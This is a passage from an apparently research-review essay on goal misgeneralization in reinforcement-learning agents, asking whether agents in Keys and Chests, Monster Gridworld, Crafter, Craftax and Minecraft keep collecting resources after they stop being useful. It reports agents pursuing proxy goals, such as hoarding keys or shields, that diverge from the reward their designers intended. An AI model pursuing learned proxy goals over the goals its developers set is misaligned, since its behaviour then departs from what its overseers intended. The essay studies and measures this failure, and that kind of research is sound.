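Naderi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing combinations. They selected 3,483 states where the agent had an iron pickaxe and was facing a diamond, then removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of these states, the critic's estimate was highest when both were present, so the estimate depended on more than the diamond or the pickaxe alone. A similar test for surplus would add a log both when the agent still needs wood and when it has every tool, then compare the changes in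 the estimate.

Common materials are harder to test. When stone was in view, the critic usually gave a lower estimate if the agent had a wooden pickaxe than if it didn't, even though the agent needs one to mine stone. The larger inventory lowered the estimate more than the ability to mine raised it, and the same may happen with wood. Editing a state can also create combinations that the agent rarely or never saw in training, and the critic's estimates for these may mean little. The results also come from a single training run.

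More fundamentally, the critic predicts reward, while the policy chooses the actions. An agent might habitually cut useless logs even though its critic correctly predicted that doing so would earn nothing. Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch between critic and policy in CoinRun. The critic gave its highest estimates to states where the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, next to the coin's usual place in training. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it, instead of stopping there.

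## What agents do when resources stop being useful

Some trained agents keep collecting an item after it has stopped being useful. Mice in Keys and Chests fetched keys when there were too few chests to use them on, and agents in Monster Gridworld picked up shields after the last monster was dead. A critic trained in Crafter seems to conflict with these results, since it usually predicts less future reward when the inventory is fuller. Differences in how often the agents encountered useless resources during training explain much of this conflict.

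### Too many keys

Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests from Heist, a Procgen game whose levels are generated by a program, following a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. They trained the agent, a mouse, with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with four keys and eight chests, for example, each key opens one chest and no key is left over.

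When the researchers reversed the ratio without further training, the mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This happened across several training runs. The mouse's average return was also much lower than in training, and the delay may not be the only cause, because the mouse sometimes chased the key icons in its inventory instead of opening the remaining chests.

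Langosco and colleagues describe the mouse as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the mouse picked up keys more often than it earned rewards, and the two were correlated in training. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, wanting keys was close to a training-compatible goal.

Marklund and colleagues discuss the hopeful view that such mistakes are useful, because valuing means as well as ends guides an agent toward the ends. This was roughly true in the training mazes, where a mouse that pursued keys also opened plenty of chests. It stopped being true when keys became plentiful, even though the reward was correct throughout.

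### Wanting keys or walking towards them

The icon-chasing suggests that the mouse heads for anything that looks like a key, since a desire to own keys wouldn't explain it. The network receives only the current image and has no memory, so it has no record of having picked up the keys whose icons are on the screen. In training, chests were plentiful and the mouse could soon use its keys, so few icons probably stayed on the screen for long. In the test, they accumulated just as the keys in the maze were running out.

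In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The mouse had learned to seek a colour, and the key-collecting mouse may likewise have learned to seek a shape or colour that keys happen to have.

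When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game, they removed most of the scope for confusing keys in the maze with keys in the inventory. Their mouse sees a grid with separate layers for walls, the mouse itself, chests, keys in the maze and keys in the inventory. Under ordinary training, it still collected too many keys. Confusion over icons therefore isn't needed to explain the surplus, but a mouse that simply heads for every key in the maze would behave the same way.

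Langosco and colleagues do have a formal test for telling a goal from a simple reaction. It compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

One test of whether a policy is pursuing a goal compares two probabilities for the path it takes. The first is the path's probability if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability under a "device", a policy that maps observations to actions without optimising anything. In a small grid world, where a policy kept walking to the place where its goal used to be, the test gave the goal explanation a probability of 0.9999. The paper doesn't apply the test to Keys and Chests, and it acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

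The experiment leaves both readings open. The mouse found its way through mazes to the keys, which takes more than a fixed response to the square in front of it. But a goal of getting keys and a habit of walking towards them predict different behaviour only at the icons, and the mouse walked towards the icons. That favours a routine tied to the sight of keys, at least for this agent.

An agent's tendency to respond to keys can also come from outside the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moves through grid worlds towards a goal stated in its prompt. The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but the presence of a key still influenced its behaviour when the key had no function. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games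 and didn't always suppress this association in favour of the stated goal. If so, the association carries over from one game to another, but a test with an unfamiliar useless object would be needed to show whether the model responds this way to anything other than keys.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues removed the need for a resource in a different way. Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if it runs into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points, and the agent can carry at most ten.

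A good player collects shields while monsters are around and switches to apples once they are gone. The agent sees the whole grid, so it can tell when the monsters have gone. If it keeps collecting shields after that, it can't be guarding against a monster it hasn't seen.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They discarded the best and worst run in each group and tested the remaining eight agents on 100 episodes of 200 steps each. During training, the agents with 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In the longer test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples.

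Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 25 steps collected fewer shields and more apples than before, but their behaviour changed less than that of the agents trained on 200 steps. The 25-step agents had apparently learned something between "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields". Training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, which gave them the information they needed to tell these rules apart, but either rule earned a high reward in a short episode.

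The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. After the monsters had gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random, as one would expect if they took only the shields they happened to walk over. All the agents had trained for at least 3 billion steps, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the surplus shields collected by the 25-step agents. Those agents had trained in a world where shields were almost always useful.

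The same paper contains a case in which the agent itself made the resource scarce. This is the tree-chopping agent that Thorstad mentions. It earned 1 point for every tree, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. With $n$ trees left out of a maximum of ten, the chance that a new tree appeared was

$$0.3 \times \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}$$

with a minimum of one in a million. That gives about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and practically nothing with none. Early in training the agent was so slow that it always paid to chop faster. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long time.

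This agent kept learning, however, and recovered. It learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer were standing and to chop mainly when there were seven or more. Every tree earned a reward, so its overcutting wasn't a case of gathering too much of something useful only for another goal. But its recovery does show that further training can remove a rule of "chop whatever is there" once following the rule lowers the agent's reward. The mouse and the shield collectors couldn't adjust in this way because the researchers had stopped training them.

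A language model can also keep requesting information it doesn't need. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When a new expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher produced the right number of questions. When the expression had no unknowns, Gopher still produced a question, such as what the value of 6 was. Every example had included questions before the answer, so none had shown that a question could be unnecessary.

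Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### How much contrary experience an agent needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many mazes with plentiful keys a mouse must see in training before it stops collecting too many keys. A fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes had ten keys and three chests, and the rest had three keys and ten chests. They tried $\alpha$ at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%. They trained each agent for 400 million steps, then tested it in mazes with ten keys.

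A short calculation shows why a few such mazes may not be enough. Suppose that the rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1. A mouse that follows the wrong goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so

$$\text{average loss} \le (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha$$

If training stops once the average is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can stop with the wrong goal in place. The result shows only that this is possible. Keys and Chests fits the result's assumptions only approximately, since even the ordinary mazes sometimes penalise fetching keys too early.

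With standard training on a fixed mixture of mazes, the mouse misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of them had plentiful keys. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the error.

The amount of reward lost through a mistake may explain some of the difference. An agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward for the level, while a mouse that collects surplus keys may still open every chest, only later. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a chest opened at the end of a 128-step episode is still worth 88% of one opened at the start. Unless the mouse runs out of time, collecting surplus keys reduces its reward only slightly, so training does little to discourage it.

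The researchers then tried to make training concentrate on the mazes where the mouse did worst. Their method uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible return} - \text{agent's return}$$

An automatic level designer selects mazes with high regret for the mouse to practise in. If the mouse wastes time on keys, mazes with too many keys have high regret, so the designer selects more of them. This approach is called minimax regret because it aims to make the largest regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see which level it is in and comes within $\varepsilon$ of this aim, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in any mixture of the levels.

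How well this worked in practice depended on whether the designer knew the best possible return. The strongest method, ACCEL, also creates new mazes by making small changes to high-regret ones.

| Training method in Keys and Chests | Result in mazes with plentiful keys |
|---|---|
| Fixed mixture of mazes | Misgeneralized until about 10% of training mazes had plentiful keys |
| ACCEL with the exact best return | Robust at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 0.001% |
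| ACCEL with an estimated best return | Worse than the fixed mixture |

The exact regret came from the search through 21,600 sequences, which is practical only in a game this small. The estimated regret used the best return the mouse had achieved in the same maze. Suppose a maze has three chests, but the mouse has never opened more than one and still opens one each time. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is nearly two points, so the designer drops the maze that the mouse most needs to practise. This is more likely when chests are scarce, because the mouse rarely opens all of them by chance.

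The method reduced the necessary share of contrary mazes at least ten-thousandfold when the exact best return was available, but made matters worse when it wasn't. When ACCEL could freely change the number of keys and chests, it prevented the error even if the original mixture contained no mazes with plentiful keys. An agent doesn't seem to need many examples of useless keys in its original training set, as long as the training method finds or creates them and has the agent practise on them.

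In one comparison run, agents trained only in mazes with ten keys and three chests did well in those mazes but poorly when keys were scarce. If they had learned what keys are for, they should have coped better with both conditions. Each agent seems more likely to have learned how to behave at the ratio of keys to chests it was trained on.

### A critic that marks down a full inventory

Naderi and colleagues tested the Crafter critic on a copy of their PPO agent saved after 10 billion steps, when further training had begun to bring smaller improvements. Their 10,000 test episodes totaled about 9.4 million steps, with a median episode length of 632 steps.

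The critic's estimate starts high and falls steeply as an episode goes on. In the plotted episode, the agent had unlocked nearly everything except the diamond by step 300. The estimate then stayed near zero until the agent found a diamond at around step 610.

The inventory swap tested whether the critic tracked this progress through the agent's inventory. The researchers swapped only the 12 inventory entries between the early and late scenes, leaving the landscape, creatures and health unchanged. In 89.1% of the 10,000 episodes, the estimate was lower with the late inventory than with the early one in both scenes. The rate is 90.0% after excluding 100 episodes in which the two inventories were identical and the swap could have no effect.

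Crafter's once-only rewards explain why. If one leaves the small health rewards aside, the value of a state is roughly the sum of the achievements that are still locked, each discounted by the time until the agent unlocks it:

$$V \approx \sum_{i\ \text{still locked}} \mathbb{E}\left[0.99^{\,t_i-1}\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of steps until the agent unlocks achievement $i$, and the term is zero if it never does. Once the agent unlocks an achievement, that achievement's term disappears for the rest of the episode. The agent has no memory of what it has unlocked, but its inventory is a partial record. If it is carrying an iron pickaxe, it must already have collected wood, stone, coal and iron, placed a table and a furnace, and made all three pickaxes. Those achievements account for nine of the 22 points, so at most 13 are left.

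A full inventory doesn't always lower the estimate, though. In the diamond test, having an iron pickaxe raised the critic's estimate when there was a diamond to use it on. Iron showed a similar pattern. In 87.7% of 6,567 states, the estimate was highest when the agent had a stone pickaxe and iron was in view. Replacing a ripe plant in front of the agent with an unripe one lowered the estimate in 99.3% of 1,883 states, by about 0.65 points on average. The critic has therefore learned something about when objects are useful, at least when the reward is one step away.

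These tests all used states from just before the agent succeeded, so they don't cover a spare log that might be useful in five minutes. They replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the comparison wasn't with an entirely useless object.

### From the critic to the axe

The 89.1% doesn't show how one extra log affects the estimate, because the swap changed tools and materials together. The large number of episodes makes the figure precise for this agent, but with only one training run, it doesn't show how much another agent would differ.

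The critic also doesn't choose the actions. The policy does, and it may have learned something different from the critic, as it did in CoinRun. When the policy ran out of reward in Crafter, its most striking response was to walk into lava, which concerns survival more than gathering.

The critic does influence the policy during training, however. PPO judges an action partly by how the estimate changes afterwards:

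$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Suppose the agent picks up a spare log that earns nothing, and the estimate falls from 5.0 to 4.9 because the inventory looks a little fuller. Then $\delta = 0.99 \times 4.9 - 5.0 \approx -0.15$. If the estimate had stayed at 5.0, the result would have been −0.05. The spare log looks a tenth of a point worse than it should, and training would push the policy slightly away from collecting it.

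This would happen only if a spare log lowered the estimate when the agent already had several, and if the later rewards that PPO also takes into account didn't cancel the effect. The swap doesn't measure either of these. Still, this effect is a plausible way for once-only rewards to work against hoarding, and it has no counterpart in Keys and Chests.

### Why the agents differ

| | Keys and Chests | Monster Gridworld, 25-step agents | Crafter |
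|---|---|---|---|
| What earned a reward | Every chest | Every apple | Each achievement once |
| What holding more of the resource meant in training | More chests the agent could open | Protection from monsters that were nearly always there | Fewer achievements left to unlock |
| How often the resource was useless in training | Hardly ever | Rarely | For long stretches late in many episodes |
| What the researchers measured | Behaviour | Behaviour | The critic's estimate |

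The reward rule probably explains why the Crafter critic gives a lower estimate when the inventory is full. In the training mazes of Keys and Chests, a mouse with three keys could open three more chests, so an accurate critic should have predicted more reward for it than for a mouse with one key in the same maze. If someone ran the inventory swap on that agent, adding keys would probably raise the estimate. The lower estimate in Crafter doesn't necessarily mean that its agent is any better at recognizing surplus.

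Differences in experience better explain the agents' behaviour. A Crafter agent that survives long enough reaches a late stage in every episode when it has made its tools and more wood brings no reward, so it gets practice at having enough. The mouse in Langosco and colleagues' mazes never had that experience, and the 25-step shield collectors seldom did. When researchers gave it to similar agents, through longer episodes or enough mazes with plentiful keys, most of the surplus collection disappeared.

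This suggests that an agent will tend to keep collecting a particular item if the item was nearly always useful in training and stopping brought little benefit. It isn't evidence of a general gathering habit, because the mice could over-collect only keys and the Gridworld agents only shields. A mouse might have ignored an item it had never seen before.

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld experiment could be adapted to Crafter. A researcher could train one group of agents on episodes that end after 100 steps, while wood is still useful, and another on full-length episodes. Both groups would then start a long episode with every tool already in the inventory, and the researcher would count how much wood they collect. Adding an unfamiliar, useless material to the same map would help to distinguish a routine for wood from a general gathering habit, which isn't possible with the keys and shields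 experiments.

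## Whether gathering skills carry over to new goals

The mice that collected useless keys had learned a single task, so nobody could test whether they would still collect the keys when given a different goal. Researchers have trained agents to pursue many goals in crafting games for about a decade. These agents can use familiar gathering skills in tasks they haven't practised, but the studies provide very little evidence about whether they also gather when a task doesn't require it.

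### How one agent can serve many goals

The policy of a goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an input:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Facing the same tree, the agent might chop if $g$ is a table and walk on if $g$ is a lake. Because one network computes the response to every goal, practice on one goal also changes behaviour under the others. This sharing can help an agent with a goal it has rarely practised. It could also spread a habit. If chopping helps with nearly every training goal, the network may learn to chop while paying little attention to $g$.

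In a hierarchical agent, a controller picks skills such as "get wood" or "use workbench", and each skill runs until it returns control. The skill doesn't have to take the goal as an input. If the agent collects more than it needs, the controller could be calling "get wood" too often, or the skill could be stopping too late. The controller may be a person's written plan, a search program, a trained network or a language model. If a person writes the plan, the agent never decides whether to gather.

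### Policy sketches

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) trained hierarchical agents in a small two-dimensional crafting world. The agent walks up to objects and uses them. Using a raw material adds it to the inventory, and using a crafting station turns what the agent carries into something else. Each task is to produce a particular object, and the harder ones require tools along the way. For example, to pick up a gold nugget across water, the agent must collect wood and iron, make a bridge at a workbench, and cross. It earns a reward only when it completes the whole task.

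For each task, a person writes a policy sketch, a short list of named steps. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the examples "get wood, use workbench" for making planks and "get wood, use toolshed" for making sticks. At first, the agent does not know what the names mean. It can learn from the sketches only that both tasks begin with the same step.

The agent learns what each step involves as follows:

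1. Each step name has its own small neural network, called a sub-policy, which sees the current state and chooses either a movement, an interaction or a special stop action.
2. When a sub-policy stops, the next one in the sketch takes over.
3. When the agent completes a task, the reward strengthens the choices of every sub-policy that took part. The "get wood" network therefore learns from planks, sticks and every other task that includes it.

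For the sub-policy of step $b$, with parameters $\theta_b$, the update is proportional to

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{i}\bigl(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\bigr)\,\nabla_{\theta_b}\log \pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The outer sum covers the tasks $\tau$ whose sketches include $b$, and the inner sum covers the moments when $b$ was in control. The number $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed, and $c_\tau$ is the critic for task $\tau$. Tasks share one sub-policy for each step, such as getting wood, but each task has its own critic because the same step can lead to different rewards in different tasks. When Andreas and colleagues replaced the critic with a single constant, the agent reached less than half the full version's performance after 3 million episodes.

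Training began with the shortest sketches because an agent that starts out acting at random almost never finishes a task of four or five steps. Longer sketches followed once the average reward on every current task had passed 0.8.

To test transfer, the researchers withheld two tasks whose sketches had four steps and trained on the rest. In one test, the agent received the sketches of the withheld tasks and ran the matching sub-policies without further training. In the other, it received no sketch and had to learn by trial and error which sub-policies to run. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent completed its task.

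| Agent | Full set of training tasks | New tasks with a sketch | New tasks without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sub-policies | 89 | 77 | 76 |
| One network that receives the sketch as input | 49 | 1 | Not applicable |
| A separate policy for each task | 44 | Not applicable | 1 |
| An agent that discovers its own skills | 47 | Not applicable | 42 |

"Get wood" evidently worked in sequences the agent had never practised. This counts against the narrowest version of the routine view, in which an agent memorises one chain of actions from the first log to the final object. But the world, the materials and the individual steps were familiar, and there were only two new tasks. The 1% in the second row also shows that an agent given a description of a new task doesn't necessarily carry anything over to it.

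### Subtask graphs and skill graphs

A sketch gives the agent its steps in order. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018) let the agent choose the steps and their order. They gave it a subtask graph, which lists each available step with its reward and the steps that must come before it. To light a furnace, for instance, the agent might need either firewood or coal. It already had a trained skill for every step and had to earn as much reward as possible before time ran out.

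The agent first learned to imitate a rule that works out how valuable each step is as a means. The rule starts from

$$\hat U = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\,(x_i + e_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, $x_i$ is 1 once the agent has completed the step, and $e_i$ is 1 once its prerequisites are in place. Sohn and colleagues replaced the strict "and" and "or" of the prerequisites with smooth approximations, so that a program can calculate how much $\hat U$ would rise if the agent completed a given step $k$:

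$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{2}\,r_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial x_k}$$

Suppose making a pickaxe loses 0.2 points, three minerals worth 1 point each require it, and each derivative is 0.5. The pickaxe scores $-0.1 + 0.75 = 0.65$. A bow that earns 0.5 points and leads to nothing else scores 0.25, so the pickaxe ranks higher under the rule. If the minerals disappear from the graph, the pickaxe's score falls to −0.1, below the bow's, because its positive value came only from the steps it made possible.

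The rule gives the agent half of each reward for getting ready to take a step, even if it never takes that step. This is a mild form of treating a means as an end. After the imitation stage, the agent trained further on the true rewards and learned to take distance into account.

Sohn and colleagues generated 640 graphs from Minecraft's recipes, trained an agent on 200 and tested it on the other 440. The agent averaged 8.19 points on the new graphs, compared with 6.16 for the rule it had imitated, 3.39 for always taking the available step with the largest immediate reward, and 2.79 for choosing at random. In one recorded run, the agent began by working towards a step with a negative reward because many other steps depended on it.

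A second test world had randomly generated graphs, some with steps that earned an immediate reward but blocked more valuable ones. In Sohn and colleagues' example, the agent avoided these distractors until it had completed the most valuable step. Its performance fell as the graphs grew. On a scale from 0 for random choices to 1 for the best possible result, it scored 0.82 on new graphs of the training size and 0.53 on the largest.

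Haoqi Yuan and colleagues later brought skill graphs to Minecraft with Plan4MC (2023). In *ActSWM*, Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe it as learning reusable skills and planning over a graph of them. A planner like this should call a gathering skill only when its plan includes one. If such an agent collected too much, the likely cause would be an error in the graph or a skill that didn't stop in time.

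### Hundreds of goals in Craftax

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines 512 possible goals in Craftax and 136 in Craftax-Classic. Some require an exact quantity, such as holding five logs. Others require owning a particular tool, reaching a dungeon level, or standing with a certain block or creature on a particular side. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal it was given, so an agent told to make a stone pickaxe gets no reward for the wood and stone it gathers first.

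Agents usually learn from an episode only about the goal they were pursuing. Matthews and colleagues' method, which they call LEO, learns about all the goals from every step. For each goal $g$, a network estimates $Q_g(s,a)$, the discounted reward that the goal will bring if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Training reduces the total error

$$\sum_g \Bigl(R_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a') - Q_g(s,a)\Bigr)^2$$

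where $R_g(s')$ is the reward under goal $g$ for reaching the next state $s'$. If the agent cuts a log on its way to building a table, the network learns how to hold one log. It can also learn from the same step that cutting the log brought the agent no closer to a lake. The key-collecting mice had almost no contrary experience of this kind.

Learning about 512 goals at once with LEO slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one. Repeating the calculation separately for each goal would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

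However, LEO's network has to produce estimates for every goal, including the hundreds the agent isn't pursuing, and it often does worse than ordinary methods on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues therefore paired it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network. In one example, the LEO network learned early to obtain a piece of coal, but did so unreliably. Its occasional successes provided examples for the other network, which eventually did much better. The best version of the pair had the highest average success in both games.

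The table shows the percentage of attempts in which one version of the pair achieved selected goals after a billion steps, averaged over five training runs. For goals that involve standing beside something, the percentage is also averaged over the four directions.

| Goal | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 1 log | 100 | 100 |
| Hold 9 logs | 98 | 90 |
| Hold 1 piece of coal | 98 | 57 |
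| Own a stone pickaxe | 91 | 87 |
| Hold 1 piece of iron | 0 | 1 |
| Stand beside grass | 100 | 100 |
| Stand beside water | 96 | 78 |
| Stand beside a cow | 100 | 99 |

The stone pickaxe result is good evidence that an agent can learn to gather materials as a means to a goal, since wood and stone brought no reward when the pickaxe was the goal. But the same networks were rewarded for wood and stone under other goals, and probably reused what they had learned there. The lack of milestone rewards may also explain why the agent almost never obtained iron. Naderi and colleagues' PPO agent, which received a reward for every milestone, made iron pickaxes in 35% of its episodes after a tenth as many steps.

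Matthews and colleagues tested their agents in newly generated worlds, but on goals the agents had already practised. They found that practising some goals can help with others. When they trained agents on random subsets of the goals, success at making a stone pickaxe tended to rise with the size of the subset, probably because the extra goals led agents to explore useful intermediate steps. But the agents always practised making the pickaxe, because every subset included that goal. Matthews and colleagues also point out that LEO treats each goal independently, whereas a network that receives the goal as an input can generalise between goals.

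### A hundred thousand tasks in Minecraft

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in Minecraft on about 100,000 tasks, which a program generated by varying the world, starting point, target and camera position. Instead of a written instruction, the agent receives the type of interaction required and a picture of the scene from another viewpoint with the target marked. It may have to approach the target, break it, use it, or hunt it with a sword or bow.

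After the agent had learned to imitate recorded play, reinforcement learning with PPO raised its average success rate from 7% to 28%, and its archery success rate from less than 1% to 28%. When the target was out of sight at the start and the agent had 600 steps, or about 30 seconds, it succeeded 48% of the time. Agents without the imitation stage failed to learn, and performance collapsed late in training without a penalty for departing from the imitated policy, much as in VPT.

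Cai and colleagues tested a different kind of novelty from the crafting-world studies by moving the agent into two other simulated 3D environments and onto a small robot car. They translated its Minecraft controls by fixed rules and did not train it further. In one test, where a box hid a ball from the car, the car reached the ball in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 3 of 12 for the agent before reinforcement learning.

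The agent also improved at one of the transfer tasks, collecting fruit in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, so something useful for collecting had carried over to a different game. But a person marked the fruit to collect, so the agent only had to find and reach it. The Minecraft tasks didn't require working through the tech tree either, because the program supplied whatever tools the agent needed, such as a bow and 64 arrows for archery.

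### A shared skill and a shared motive

These agents have gathering skills that serve many goals, meaning they can collect a resource when a goal requires it. A general habit would also require a motive, shared across goals, to collect resources when the current goal doesn't require them. An agent that can collect wood for fifty different goals may still ignore it when pursuing a goal that doesn't need wood.

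An experimenter can measure them separately:

$$\text{skill} = P(\text{gets the wood} \mid \text{goal needs wood})$$

$$\text{motive} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{surplus wood} \mid \text{goal needs no wood}\right]$$

An agent could score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. Success rates can show the skill but are poor evidence of the motive, because an agent that cuts five logs on its way to a lake still succeeds if it arrives in time. Matthews and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 for the ordinary network, so five extra steps reduce the reward by only about 2.5%.

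An agent may not use a skill it has, even when the skill would help. Cai and colleagues suspect that their agent learned through imitation to block attacks with a shield and to climb by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself. Reinforcement learning hadn't rewarded these skills, and the agent rarely used them even when a task required them.

The next table shows how much opportunity each study gave its agents to gather unnecessarily.

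| Study | What decides whether to gather | Goals that need no gathering | What the results show about unnecessary gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sketches | A person's sketch, or a trained controller | None in the crafting world | Nothing |
| Subtask graphs | A trained controller that reads the graph | None in the mining world | The agent postponed harmful steps in an example from the other world |
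| Craftax goals | One network that receives the goal | At least 28 of the 136 in Craftax-Classic | Only whether the agent reached the goal |
| Minecraft target tasks | One network that receives a marked picture | All "approach" tasks | Only whether the agent reached the target |

In the policy-sketch study, every crafting task requires materials, so walking past all of them is never the right choice. A single skill could still collect too much, because the "get wood" network receives the state but not the task as input and can't adjust the amount to what the agent is making. If one task needed two pieces and another needed one, a sub-policy that always took two would collect too much for the second. However, extra collecting takes time, and at the study's discount factor of 0.9, a four-step detour reduces the discounted final reward by 34%.

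The subtask-graph agents couldn't benefit from a surplus because they could use an item repeatedly after picking it up once. They did show restraint by avoiding distractors, but taking a distractor too early would have blocked the most valuable reward. Avoiding a harmful item is easier to learn than avoiding one that only wastes a few steps.

The 28 goals in Craftax-Classic that require no gathering are to stand beside grass, sand, water, stone, a tree, a zombie or a cow, in one of four directions. Matthews and colleagues report how often agents achieved these goals but not what they gathered along the way.

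The agent probably wasn't accumulating wood without limit, judging by its results for large quantities. In full Craftax, it succeeded in 90% of attempts when asked to hold 10 to 14 logs, 7% when asked for 15 to 19, and practically none when asked for 20 to 24. When it achieves a goal in training, it receives a new one without the world restarting, so it keeps its logs. If it had kept adding to them whatever its goal, it would often have passed 20 by accident, and LEO would have had plenty of examples from which to learn to do so on purpose. But the agent also spends wood on tables and tools, and a habit of taking two or three spare logs wouldn't show up in these figures.

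### An experiment that would separate them

None of these studies reports how much its agents gathered when their goal required no materials. Matthews and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could find out fairly easily by giving one of their agents two separate goals in the same world, one to stand beside water and the other to hold five logs, and counting the logs it cuts under each goal.

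The training method treats each goal as if the episode ended when the agent achieved it, even though the world continues, so the agent has no incentive to stock up for its next goal. If it cut logs on a short walk to water, that would be strong evidence of unnecessary gathering. Cutting none would be weaker evidence against a habit, because the agent practised this goal in training.

An unpractised goal would be a better test, but the agent has to be able to understand it. A new label wouldn't work, because nothing would connect it to what the agent had learned. Marking a target, as Cai and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The experiment could run in a Crafter-like world:

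1. One group of agents trains only on goals that need wood. They hold logs, make tools and reach marked targets behind stone walls, for which they need a pickaxe.
2. Other groups train on the same goals, but in 1%, 10% or 50% of their episodes the target stands in the open and needs no tools.
3. Every agent then receives a marked target of an unfamiliar kind, in full view on open ground. There are trees a few steps off the route, along with an unfamiliar material that has no use.

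Agents that have learned only the skill of gathering should walk straight to the target. Those with a general habit should collect the unfamiliar material as well as wood, while those with a gathering routine should cut only wood, and perhaps make a pickaxe even though no wall blocks the way. The training worlds would need several kinds of collectable material, because an agent that had collected only wood might not recognise that it could pick up anything else.

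Comparing the groups in the second step would show how much practice an agent needs on goals that require no gathering before it stops collecting things unnecessarily. To stop this in Keys and Chests, ordinary training required plentiful keys in about 10% of the mazes. An agent with many goals might need less of this practice if learning to ignore wood for one goal also taught it to ignore wood for others.

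## What happens when the recipes or the rewards change

If a table requires diamonds instead of wood, a general gathering habit should help an agent adapt, while a fixed routine should keep it collecting wood. Researchers have tried such changes in Crafter and Minecraft, and most agents do much worse. But an agent may also fail because it hasn't discovered the new recipe, whatever it learned about gathering.

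### Crafter with the materials shuffled

*Mars* changes three kinds of rules in Crafter. Terrain changes put things in unusual places, such as coal in grassland. Survival changes affect creatures and food, so cows may shoot arrows and zombies may be edible. Recipe changes affect what each block yields, which tool is needed to collect it, and what materials a table or furnace requires. A program checks that every achievement is still possible. The tests use seven worlds: three with one kind of change, three with two kinds, and one with all three.

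The world that changes only the recipes is the most useful for this question. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 22 achievements have each material as a direct or indirect prerequisite in the tech tree.

| Material | Source in Crafter | Source in the altered world | Count in Crafter | Count in the altered world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Trees, by hand | Grass, by hand | 13 | 13 |
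| Stone | Stone, with a wooden pickaxe | Trees, with an iron pickaxe | 8 | 6 |
| Coal | Coal, with a wooden pickaxe | Diamond blocks, by hand | 3 | 9 |
| Iron | Iron, with a stone pickaxe | Coal blocks, with a wooden pickaxe | 3 | 10 |
| Diamond | Diamond blocks, with an iron pickaxe | Stone, by hand | 0 | 14 |

In the modified game, diamonds are needed for 14 achievements, because a table requires two diamonds and every tool requires a table. Trees, the first stop in the original Crafter, yield nothing until the agent has an iron pickaxe. Wood is as useful as before but comes from grass, so an agent that heads for trees does worse than one that searches for wood in other places.

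This still doesn't clearly test for a general habit. The game has no unfamiliar materials, and the agent still earns a point for its first diamond, so picking up a diamond doesn't show that it collects things for later use. The design objection also applies, since the agent must gather materials to make any tool.

### Scores with and without retraining

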